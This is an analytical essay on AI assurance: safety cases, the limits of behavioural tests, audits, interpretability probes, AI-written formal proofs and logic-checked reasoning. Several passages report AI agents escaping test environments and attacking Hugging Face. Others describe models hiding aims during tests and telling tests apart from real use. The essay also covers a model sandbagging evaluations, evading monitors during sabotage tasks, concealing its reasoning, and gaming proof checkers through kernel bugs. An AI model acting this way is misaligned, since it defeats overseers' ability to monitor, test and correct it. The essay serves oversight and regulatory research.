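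### The escapes of 2026

In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that agents they were testing had reached systems outside their test environments. Test environments are meant to prevent this, and they are built from the kind of software that seL4's designers know how to verify. But some of the agents got out because their environments were misconfigured, and in those cases the software may have worked as designed.

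A laboratory might want its test machines to communicate only with a scoring server. If the firewall has a programming error, an agent could find a message that gets past it. A proof that the firewall forwards only what its rules allow would prevent this escape.

Now suppose the firewall has no bugs, but an engineer has mistakenly put the agent's test machine in a group that the rules allow to use the internet. The firewall forwards the agent's traffic, as its specification requires. Proving the firewall correct would not prevent this, and neither would running the agent on seL4, which enforces whatever permissions it is given.

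ARIA's call has the same limit. Its claim that defenders can win covers only attacks on the behaviour of code. A footnote excludes misconfiguration, deception of staff, tampering with suppliers' software, and leaks of information through physical signals such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on deception or compromised suppliers. This estimate is for human attackers and may not apply to AI agents, but it suggests how much damage could continue even if every proof succeeded.

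The proof can cover some of the configuration. One of ARIA's example targets is a program that computes the settings for every machine on a network from a written access policy and a list of approved devices. The proof would show that each device can reach only what the policy permits, even after someone changes the policy or removes a device. In the laboratory, an engineer would no longer sort machines into groups by hand and so could not make that mistake.

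The program would still depend on the policy and the devices' identities being correct. If the policy allows a connection that nobody recognised as a way out, the program will set up that connection on every machine. To prevent that escape, someone has to list where the agent may go, directly or through another system, and check the list against the real network. The laboratories whose environments were misconfigured could have done much of this without a theorem prover.

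Verified software is still useful for containment. Misconfiguration is easier to fix than flaws in the code, and once a laboratory has fixed it, a capable agent can exploit only those flaws. Models that can find a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD may well find one in a firewall. The disclosures suggest that a laboratory should specify the whole boundary first, then prove the parts it depends on most.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a boundary that leaves much less to configure. The design, meant to protect trained models from the most capable governments, divides the facility into strictly separate zones, connects them with devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, and uses formally verified rules for exchanges between zones. A mistaken software setting cannot make a one-way device carry data backwards. However, the design limits connectivity, and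 operators cannot freely change its software. That may suit a model that answers questions, but an agent that books travel or repairs other people's code has to reach outside systems, and its owner then needs a way to check each action it takes there.

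## The case for relying on tests, audits and safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's explanation that the model was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Nobody has a formal definition of deception that a proof checker could apply to a language model, but OpenAI's testers didn't need one because they could recognise examples.

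The main attraction of relying on tests, audits and safety cases is that they don't require a formal definition of the property being checked. The properties regulators worry about most, such as hidden aims or the ability to help build a weapon, have no agreed formal definition. Developers can't prove a property that hasn't been defined, so a rule that demanded proof would either block every advanced model or push developers into proving something easier. On this view, evidence about these properties has to come from tests, inspection of the model's internals and structured argument, but proof is welcome wherever someone can state the property precisely.

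### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that a safety case concerns a system in a given context, so a new use needs a new case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something like a test result, an operating log or a proof. An argument gives the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim.

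One of their example claims is that an AI system is safe when authorised employees use it on text from the company's own data. If the system summarises documents, its developer might split the claim up like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot send anything outside the company's network | A proof about the software that handles its connections, and a check of the settings | A permitted connection that nobody recognised as a way out |
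| It distorts something important in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries | Expert review of several thousand summaries | Test documents unlike the ones employees use |
| It passes unsuitable documents to a person | Tests with unsuitable documents, and logs from real use | A kind of document nobody thought to try |

Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, and they distinguish two kinds of limit on what a system can do. A control-based limit lies outside the model, as when the model has no network connection. An intrinsic limit lies in the model itself, as when it has been trained to refuse certain requests. Engineers can prove that a control-based limit holds if ordinary software enforces it. They cannot do the same for a learned refusal, although a developer can turn the refusal into a control-based limit by adding a separate filter.

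The argument is harder to check than any of the rows. Someone has to judge whether the three sub-claims together make the assistant acceptably safe, and no proof assistant can do that. None of the sub-claims covers an employee who relies on a summary when they should have read the contract.

Lee's team reviewed 112 studies, most of them on AI safety cases. By their classification, about 40 explicitly use test results as evidence, about 14 use formal methods and six use evidence about a model's internals. Many of the studies argue that a new system is no worse than an old one without establishing that the old one was safe, and many don't state how independent or recent their evidence is. At most a tenth link their claims to monitoring after release. This is a serious gap because a supplier can update a model without telling the companies that use it, leaving them with test results for an earlier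 version.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power when dealing with AI.

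According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for reviews of training data, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They don't cover how a model is used after training. Proof would fit best in the part on containment, where OpenAI wants stronger barriers between agents and the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company tests its own barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

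thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that completing it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The doubt is reasonable. A list of precautions supplies evidence, but a safety case also needs an argument that the precautions are enough.

A safety case also needs a reader who follows its argument. A kernel can check a proof that nobody understands, but nothing comparable exists for a safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that people now write and review safety cases in a hurry, and that AI can draft ones that read coherently without anyone understanding the system. They propose that the person who approves a system set out what they understand about it and take tests of whether they can explain, predict and challenge the reasoning. They applied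 the method to a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent and devised the tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

### What clean test results can show

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this probability equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean tests support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 3,000 support one below 1 in 1,000. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean tests, as with the self-driving car. One failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

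Three million tests of a chatbot are practical if a program can grade the answers. If a person has to spend a minute on each answer, the grading takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 person-years, roughly the effort it took to verify seL4. The resulting bound of one failure in a million may still be too weak, because a system that answers ten million questions a day could fail ten times a day without exceeding it. A bound of one in a billion would take three billion tests, again with no failures.

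The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single test than to a thousand. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user gradually changes the context. Each test of a chatbot therefore often needs to cover a whole conversation, which makes three million tests much more expensive.

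Developers have also used tests to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. For example, a model that cannot find simple flaws in software probably can't run a major cyberattack. This is a sensible use of testing, but the argument works only while models keep failing the tests, and a failure may just mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt the model.

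### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper from the company laboratory Lexsi Labs, argues that governments already expect evidence that tests cannot provide. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are often adequate for assessing bias and robustness to specified inputs, and for showing that a model has some capability. They object to using tests to show that something is absent, because a model that hides an aim during testing can leave exactly the same record as a model without that aim.

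Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If a model with that aim would pass every test, three million clean results leave the chance at 5%, because a model without the aim would have produced them too. If such a model would fail one in every 1,000 tests, 3,000 clean results lower the chance to about 0.3%. Tests can therefore provide evidence against a hidden aim when the concealment is imperfect, but the auditor cannot tell from clean results how good the concealment is. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use, and OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to track whether this happens.

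They call the wider problem the audit gap, the difference between the access to a model that a rule's evidence requires and the access that outside verifiers have. Their scale of access starts with sending the model questions and reading its answers, then rises through company documents, the model's internal signals, and its full weights and training data to state inspection at the top.

They coded 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks on this basis. A framework is green if outsiders can routinely verify what it asks for, amber if they could do so at least partly with special access, and red if they would need access that nobody yet provides at scale. No framework is wholly green. Their table has 16 amber rows and three red ones, although the text mentions four red. Singapore's testing framework is part green and part amber, and a UN resolution has no rating.

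The colours depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their table assigns the same level of access to California's SB-53 and to the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, yet one row is red and the other amber. They explain the red rating by saying that company tests and documents cannot support claims about catastrophic risk, but that concerns what the evidence can show rather than who has access to it. They say their overall finding holds under plausible changes to the coding, and the argument about hidden aims doesn't depend on the table.

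Defenders of testing reply that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what the products can do. Advanced AI has no comparable limits yet. The defenders' argument still holds for an AI with a narrow task and stable conditions, such as the assistant that summarises documents.

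### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that behave identically in tests might still differ in their internal signals. The simplest tool for finding such a difference is a linear probe. It takes the numbers a model computes while producing a response, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and flags the response if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using examples they have labelled honest or deceptive.

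Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those are good results, but deception may be rare in practice. If a model gives a million responses and 100 are deceptive, a probe with the same rates would catch at least 95 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 honest responses. Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The flags would be useful for deciding what to investigate, but a single flag would be poor grounds for withdrawing a model. Such a probe may also miss an aim that has not yet led to any deceptive response.

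They also cite a contest in which teams looked for an objective that others had hidden in a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals and access to its training data did better than a team with neither, so the contest does not show how much the tools contributed.

Outside verifiers can rarely run such experiments, because they lack access to the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial. A developer would supply three kinds of evidence for a specific claim:

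- a probe that detects the relevant internal signal
- an experiment that alters internal signals to see which of them the behaviour depends on
- a comparison showing that the signal appeared during safety training

An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three on secure hardware, then publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Part of this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but not for the largest ones.

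The trial would cover only claims that a verifier can test on new examples, such as the claim that a model refuses to help make a biological weapon. The claim that a model has no hidden aims does not qualify as it stands, so the trial would leave out the property that makes tests inadequate.

Many researchers also consider the science too immature for regulators to rely on. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for separating these concepts, have done worse than simple probes in some studies and no better than random baselines in others. Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards more modest goals. A developer could also game a probe by training a model to give the right reading without making it any safer. Some researchers hope to build formal proofs from such findings, but that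 would take a far more exact understanding of the network than a probe provides.

Seth and Sankarapu concede most of this, which is why they want the trial to be voluntary. They hope that three independent kinds of evidence will be harder to game than one. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims instead of accepting weak evidence for broad ones. That is sound advice whatever the trial's result, because a developer required to make a claim nobody can support will produce paperwork instead of evidence.

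A developer can also write a safety case that does not depend on the model's aims. In this approach, called AI control, the developer argues that its safeguards would limit the harm even if the model were working against them. Proofs about firewalls and permissions can support much of this argument, but they do not rule out harm done through permitted channels. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now also monitors its frontier models in most settings, partly by reading the reasoning they write out. This helps only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what the models are doing.

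## Whether AI-written proofs can be trusted when nobody can read them

In the past, a regulator could not reasonably have required formal proof for most software, because so few people could produce it. A team of specialists took years to prove the seL4 microkernel correct. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, but their proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Formalising mathematics has also been slow. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimates that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when the computer already has all the definitions.

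AI has cut this labour very quickly. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected it to make verification vastly cheaper. He argued that a model's hallucinations would do no harm because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a Galois employee reports that Claude could at that stage complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole job.

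Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, after he and Richard Taylor had spent a year repairing a gap. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had rewritten the proof in Lean in 11 days, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. According to Anthropic (2026), the Lean version has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that most Lean proofs build on. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that people gave only occasional high-level guidance.

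Claude's agents divided the work through Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others. An earlier attempt had stalled when the agents lost track of the project's state. Anthropic says the final run produced about six billion output tokens (words or pieces of words). At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the run would cost $300,000, which is a lot for one theorem but probably less than employing a team of specialists for several years.

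### The Riemann Hypothesis

Anyone who doubts the Fermat formalisation can still read Wiles. That was not possible with the next proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend from the values of s where this sum makes sense to every complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution.

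Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* guesses that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 26 years of full-time work to read it. (Many news reports also mention 250,000 pages. That figure was a joke, for which Alpöge has apologised, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).)

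A day later, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their declaration. Mint (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. Neither organisation belongs to Anthropic, though both want people to trust Lean. They relied on a series of checks, each guarding against a different way of being fooled.

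The simplest check was to build the code. Dozens of people compiled all 175,187 modules without errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This shows that the code proves something, but not that it proves the Riemann Hypothesis.

A proof can be valid but worthless if it uses the wrong definitions. In *MENTA v6*, a post on the Lean community's forum, González (2025) announced a "full" formalisation of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a comment in the code that described the zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. A placeholder that always equals 1, for example, has no zeros, so the hypothesis would be trivially true of it and a proof of that would be worthless.

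Alpöge's checkers therefore used two independent tools to compare his theorem with Mathlib's definition, RiemannHypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on that definition the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to fit the proof. The same project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a result about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if its definitions had been badly wrong. The comparison tools were also a recent precaution. In a December 2025 forum discussion, Rute (2025) had urged the community to test one of them, Comparator, thoroughly before anyone really needed it.

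The next check was for hidden assumptions. Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so someone could declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a log of the checks, found that Alpöge's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Some of those theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not to the wider families of functions for which mathematicians expect similar results.

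Lean source files also posed a security risk. They can run code while being compiled, so a malicious file might tamper with the software that is supposed to check it. The verifiers avoided this by exporting the definitions and proofs to a file with no runnable code and giving that file to the checkers.

Finally, they used several checkers in case one had a bug. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions that a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, in the summer of 2026. Alpöge's exported proof passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust, and con-leche, whose developers have formally proved that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. Lean4Lean, the reimplementation of Lean's kernel, also accepted all the modules. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026)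 reports that on 22 November Lean's official kernel was still checking the full export and an end-to-end check was also unfinished. The certification therefore came before all the checks had finished, though the completed ones had found no errors.

### What agreement between checkers leaves open

According to Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This is nearly right, but the statement, the comparison tools and the export must also be correct. A joint failure may also be more likely than this suggests. Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bug that would let a given false proof through. If their bugs are unrelated, both fail about once in a million. If a tenth of those bugs come from a misunderstanding that the two programmers share, both fail about once in 10,000. Writing checkers in different languages helps with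 ordinary slips, but they all implement the same logical rules. A formally verified checker such as con-leche is a better defence against shared misunderstandings, although it still depends on a compiler and a processor.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, a joint failure is very unlikely, and mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true. A regulator is in a harder position, because a company that needs a certificate to sell its product gains from a false proof that passes, and so might an AI system with aims of its own. Kleppmann's argument that invented steps do no harm works for accidental errors, which are very unlikely to hit a flaw in the checker, but it works less well for a model that searches for flaws.

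Training could encourage that search. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes how AI companies use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to teach models to write Lean. If the reward depends on whether Lean accepts a proof, a model that stumbles on a kernel bug earns the same reward as one that finds a real proof. Recent models are also good at finding such bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests of its own models turned up previously unknown bugs in the Rust compiler, which turns nanoda's source code into a running program. These bugs show that AI can find flaws in the software beneath a checker, though they do not mean that nanoda itself is faulty.

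A regulator can make cheating much harder by copying Alpöge's verifiers. It would accept proofs only as exported files that cannot run code, run them through several checkers on its own machines, and reject any axiom not on a published list. None of this requires a mathematician to read the proof, and the computing time is a small burden compared with the damage a false certificate could do.

Comparison with an established statement is harder for software, because most software has nothing like Mathlib's definition to compare with. Anthropic and several partners ran into this problem with FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. They proved in Lean that the protocol is sound. But the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its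 provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that all three match. Someone has to check the Lean statements by hand to find out whether they do.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Regulators are more likely to care about hospital or bank software than about proofs about prime numbers. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, published a large trial of AI-written proofs about ordinary code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries, which are reusable pieces of code that help other programs do things like open images or unpack compressed files. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing.

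The fuzz tests provided a starting point for deciding what to prove about each library. Each test passes random data to one of the library's functions and checks whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a specification, roughly that the function does not crash on any input within stated conditions, and then wrote a proof that the function meets it.

The fuzz tests are a sensible source of specifications. They existed before the study, so Claude did not choose what each library had to satisfy, and a reviewer can compare each specification with the test it came from.

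Claude proved that 239 entry points, the functions through which other programs call a library, do not crash under the stated conditions. The proofs cover compiled code, the instructions that a RISC-V processor carries out, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which seL4's original proof had to assume was correct. The proof assistant Rocq checked the results. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is hundreds of times the length of seL4's original proof and roughly 750,000 lines per entry point.

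Where Claude could not prove a specification, the reason was sometimes a real bug. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports hundreds of hidden bugs, including:

- a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory
- a read outside the permitted memory that depended on the order of operations on open files
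- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files
- a logic error that made it possible to get round a restriction on loading files

The image decoder is the best example of what proof adds. Fuzzers usually use small inputs, which run faster, so they could have tested that decoder for many more years without reaching 64 MB. A proof has to cover inputs of every size. The decompression counter is a more ordinary mistake. If a program subtracts 1 from a 32-bit counter that is at zero and cannot hold negative numbers, the counter jumps to 4,294,967,295, and a loop that relies on it may run far past the end of the data. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

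The guarantees are narrower than the term "verified library" implies. They cover an average of about two entry points per library, and only for programs that run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, with all their library code built into one file. Busy servers often run many threads. Most laptops, phones and servers do not use RISC-V processors, and the proofs do not apply to the same library compiled for a different processor, because the instructions are different. The proofs also use a mathematical model of Linux, so they depend on the real Linux behaving like the model.

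A function that never crashes may still be wrong. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every X-ray would satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes.

Anthropic was reporting on its own model, and Theorem's business is verification, so both companies gain from a good result. That interest matters little for the proofs, because Rocq applies the same rules whoever wrote them. It matters more for the choice of libraries, the translation of tests into specifications and the models of Linux and the processor, which require human judgement. In Metz's article, Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, comments on the field in general and agrees that "it is possible to do something that was not possible before", but he also runs a start-up that verifies software with AI. Metz adds that software is much messier than mathematics, and that applications can still behave in ways their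 designers did not foresee.

The cost is harder to judge than the result. If Claude used as many output tokens per line as it did for Fermat, about 460, then 180 million lines would take about 83 billion tokens. At the same assumed price of $50 per million tokens, that is about $4 million, or $34,000 per library. This is only a guess, since proofs about machine code are repetitive and may need far fewer tokens per line. A company that makes medical devices could still afford $34,000 for a component on which patients depend, but a volunteer who maintains a free library could not. A regulator could reasonably start asking for proofs that small, critical components do not crash or corrupt memory. It has much less reason to ask for proof that a large program does what its users want, because someone would first have to write down what that is.

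Another Anthropic experiment suggests how much depends on that step. Researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in old versions of four projects by arguing informally that the code was correct. It found all 21 when they told it which rule each piece of code was supposed to obey, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. Several recent Claude models had memorized many of the older bugs in training, so both totals may be too high, but that would not explain such a large gap.

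### Whether anyone has to understand the proof

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, accepts that the computer has checked Alpöge's proof. When asked whether he understands it, he answered "Not yet" and said he still had to do the work (Texas Public Radio, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it. Alpöge has said that he published the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

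The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has since said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. He also expects the journey to real understanding to be "long and difficult".

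There is also a proof that people can read. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote the 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it, so for now they have better evidence for the proof that nobody can read.

Mathematicians want to understand a proof mainly because its ideas may help them prove other things. A regulator needs to know whether the claim is true and who can answer for it if things go wrong. The checks on Alpöge's proof show that people can establish that a claim is true without understanding its proof. Whether anyone can answer for the claim depends on how much they have to read besides the proof.

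Suppose a hospital buys an image viewer with a proof that its decoder cannot crash, and the decoder crashes during an operation. The investigator doesn't need to read 750,000 lines of proof. If the proof is valid, something in the trusted base must have failed. Perhaps the hospital installed a version compiled for another processor, ran several threads, or had a faulty memory chip. Perhaps the real operating system did something the model left out, or the specification did not cover this kind of crash. If none of these explains it, the checker may have a bug. A person can investigate each possibility, and a particular person or company can be responsible for it. Investigators don't have such a list of possible causes when their only evidence is that a product passed its tests.

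That argument assumes that someone has read the specification and the models. The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, using definitions that other people had already used and examined. Claude wrote the 239 specifications, and their meaning depends on the models of the processor and of Linux. If no person has read all of this, the hospital's supplier is vouching for a statement it has not read, even if the proof is perfect. A regulator could therefore require a named person to sign the statement and its assumptions, and refuse any statement too long for that person to explain, while allowing proofs of any length.

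Understanding a proof also helps people judge whether its guarantee still holds after a change, and a signature cannot replace that. Anyone who reads the short proof about the drug pump can see that it uses nothing about the program that requests the doses, so replacing that program would not affect the guarantee. Nobody can work this out by reading a 750,000-line proof. If a library's maintainers change it, they need an AI to produce a new proof, and until it does they cannot tell whether the old guarantee still holds. The new proof can come from any model, so they needn't depend on the original company. But a supplier that cannot obtain one quickly would have to choose between delaying an urgent security fix and releasing it without a guarantee.

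Experiments could settle part of the disagreement over whether to accept such proofs. To test the checkers, a public body could offer a large prize to anyone who, using any AI they like, gets all of them to accept a plainly false statement, such as 0 = 1, from an inert export. Several years without a winner would be much better evidence that the checkers can be trusted than another enormous proof that passed. Researchers could also plant errors in some of the 239 specifications and count how many an independent reviewer catches.

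The most useful evidence would come from using the libraries. Researchers could compare the crashes and memory errors that users and attackers find over the next few years in entry points with proofs and in similar entry points without them. An independent team could also repeat the study on libraries of its own choosing, compiled for the processors that hospitals and banks use, and publish what it spent and how often it failed. If the entry points with proofs kept crashing in ordinary use, the most likely explanation would be that the models of Linux and the processor were wrong, which better proof checkers would not fix.

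## Whether reasoning and rules in ordinary language can be translated into logic

When Claude wrote its proofs about software libraries, it could start from tests that engineers had already written as code, but most decisions that regulators care about start from rules in ordinary language, such as hospital protocols, lending policies and benefit rules. The reasons an AI system gives when it applies these rules are in ordinary language too. A kernel or solver can't check the rules or the reasons until someone translates them into logic.

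A regulator could rely on reading a system's stated reasons, without translating them into logic, only if those reasons showed how the system actually reached its answer.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing forces it to write down everything that affected the answer. To test whether it does, a researcher can add a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model answers C with the hint and B without it, the hint changed the answer, and a complete chain of thought would mention it.

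Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but anyone can repeat the test on a new one.

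Developers have a more urgent reason to read a model's stated reasoning, which is to catch misbehavior. Monitorability is the extent to which a reader can do this. Gizmodo recalls that in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports that assessment. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation on purpose without being caught, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

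According to Forkast, a measure of how well a model controls its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from OpenAI's technical report.

These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone instructs it to hide. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, the trend is bad for any rule that relies on stated reasoning as evidence, because that evidence can get worse from one model to the next even as behaviour improves. Astra's design may add to the problem because it passes data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, which lets it do more computation between written words. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026)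 were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Handing the deduction to a solver

Checked reasoning gets round this difficulty. If a solver confirms that an answer follows from the rules, it doesn't matter whether the model found the answer by careful deduction or by taking a hint. The usual procedure is:

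1. A language model translates the rules into formulas and the case into facts.
2. A solver works out whether the proposed answer follows from the rules and facts, contradicts them, or neither.
3. If something goes wrong, the error goes back to the language model, which tries again.

Logic-LM, a 2023 system from the University of California, Santa Barbara, was an influential early system that paired a language model with a logic solver. Language models at that time often made mistakes partway through long deductions, so Logic-LM used the model only to translate problems into logic and left the deduction to the solver. When the solver rejected a formula, the model used the error message to repair it.

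Later systems apply the same idea to whole policy documents. *VERAFI* (2025) describes work by Bayless and colleagues in which a language model translates written rules into the standard input format for solvers and keeps an ordinary-language version beside each formula. Amazon has turned this approach into a product, Automated Reasoning checks, for companies that want to check what their chatbots tell customers.

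AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a service that translates a company's written policy into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. The company uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, such as its leave policy. Language models extract variables, such as length of service or whether an employee works full-time, and the rules that connect them. The company receives a report linking each rule and variable to the sentences it came from, then tests the result and puts it into use. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into values for those variables, and a solver compares them with the rules. Possible results include valid, invalid, too complex, and a warning that the translation is ambiguous. The service only reports its findings, so the company's own software has to withhold answers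 where necessary.

Language models therefore do the translating both when the company sets up its rules and when a customer asks a question. A "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. In Amazon's example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may label the statement valid.

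### One drug rule and three ways to read it

Consider a rule that a hospital might write: "Do not give drug D to patients over 65 unless kidney function is normal." The intended formula is

(Over65 and not NormalKidneys) → not GiveD

where the arrow means "if … then". The formula forbids D for older patients whose kidneys are not normal. It does not order anyone to give D, and a doctor may withhold the drug from a patient with normal kidneys for some other reason.

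A language model might instead produce

(Over65 and NormalKidneys) → GiveD

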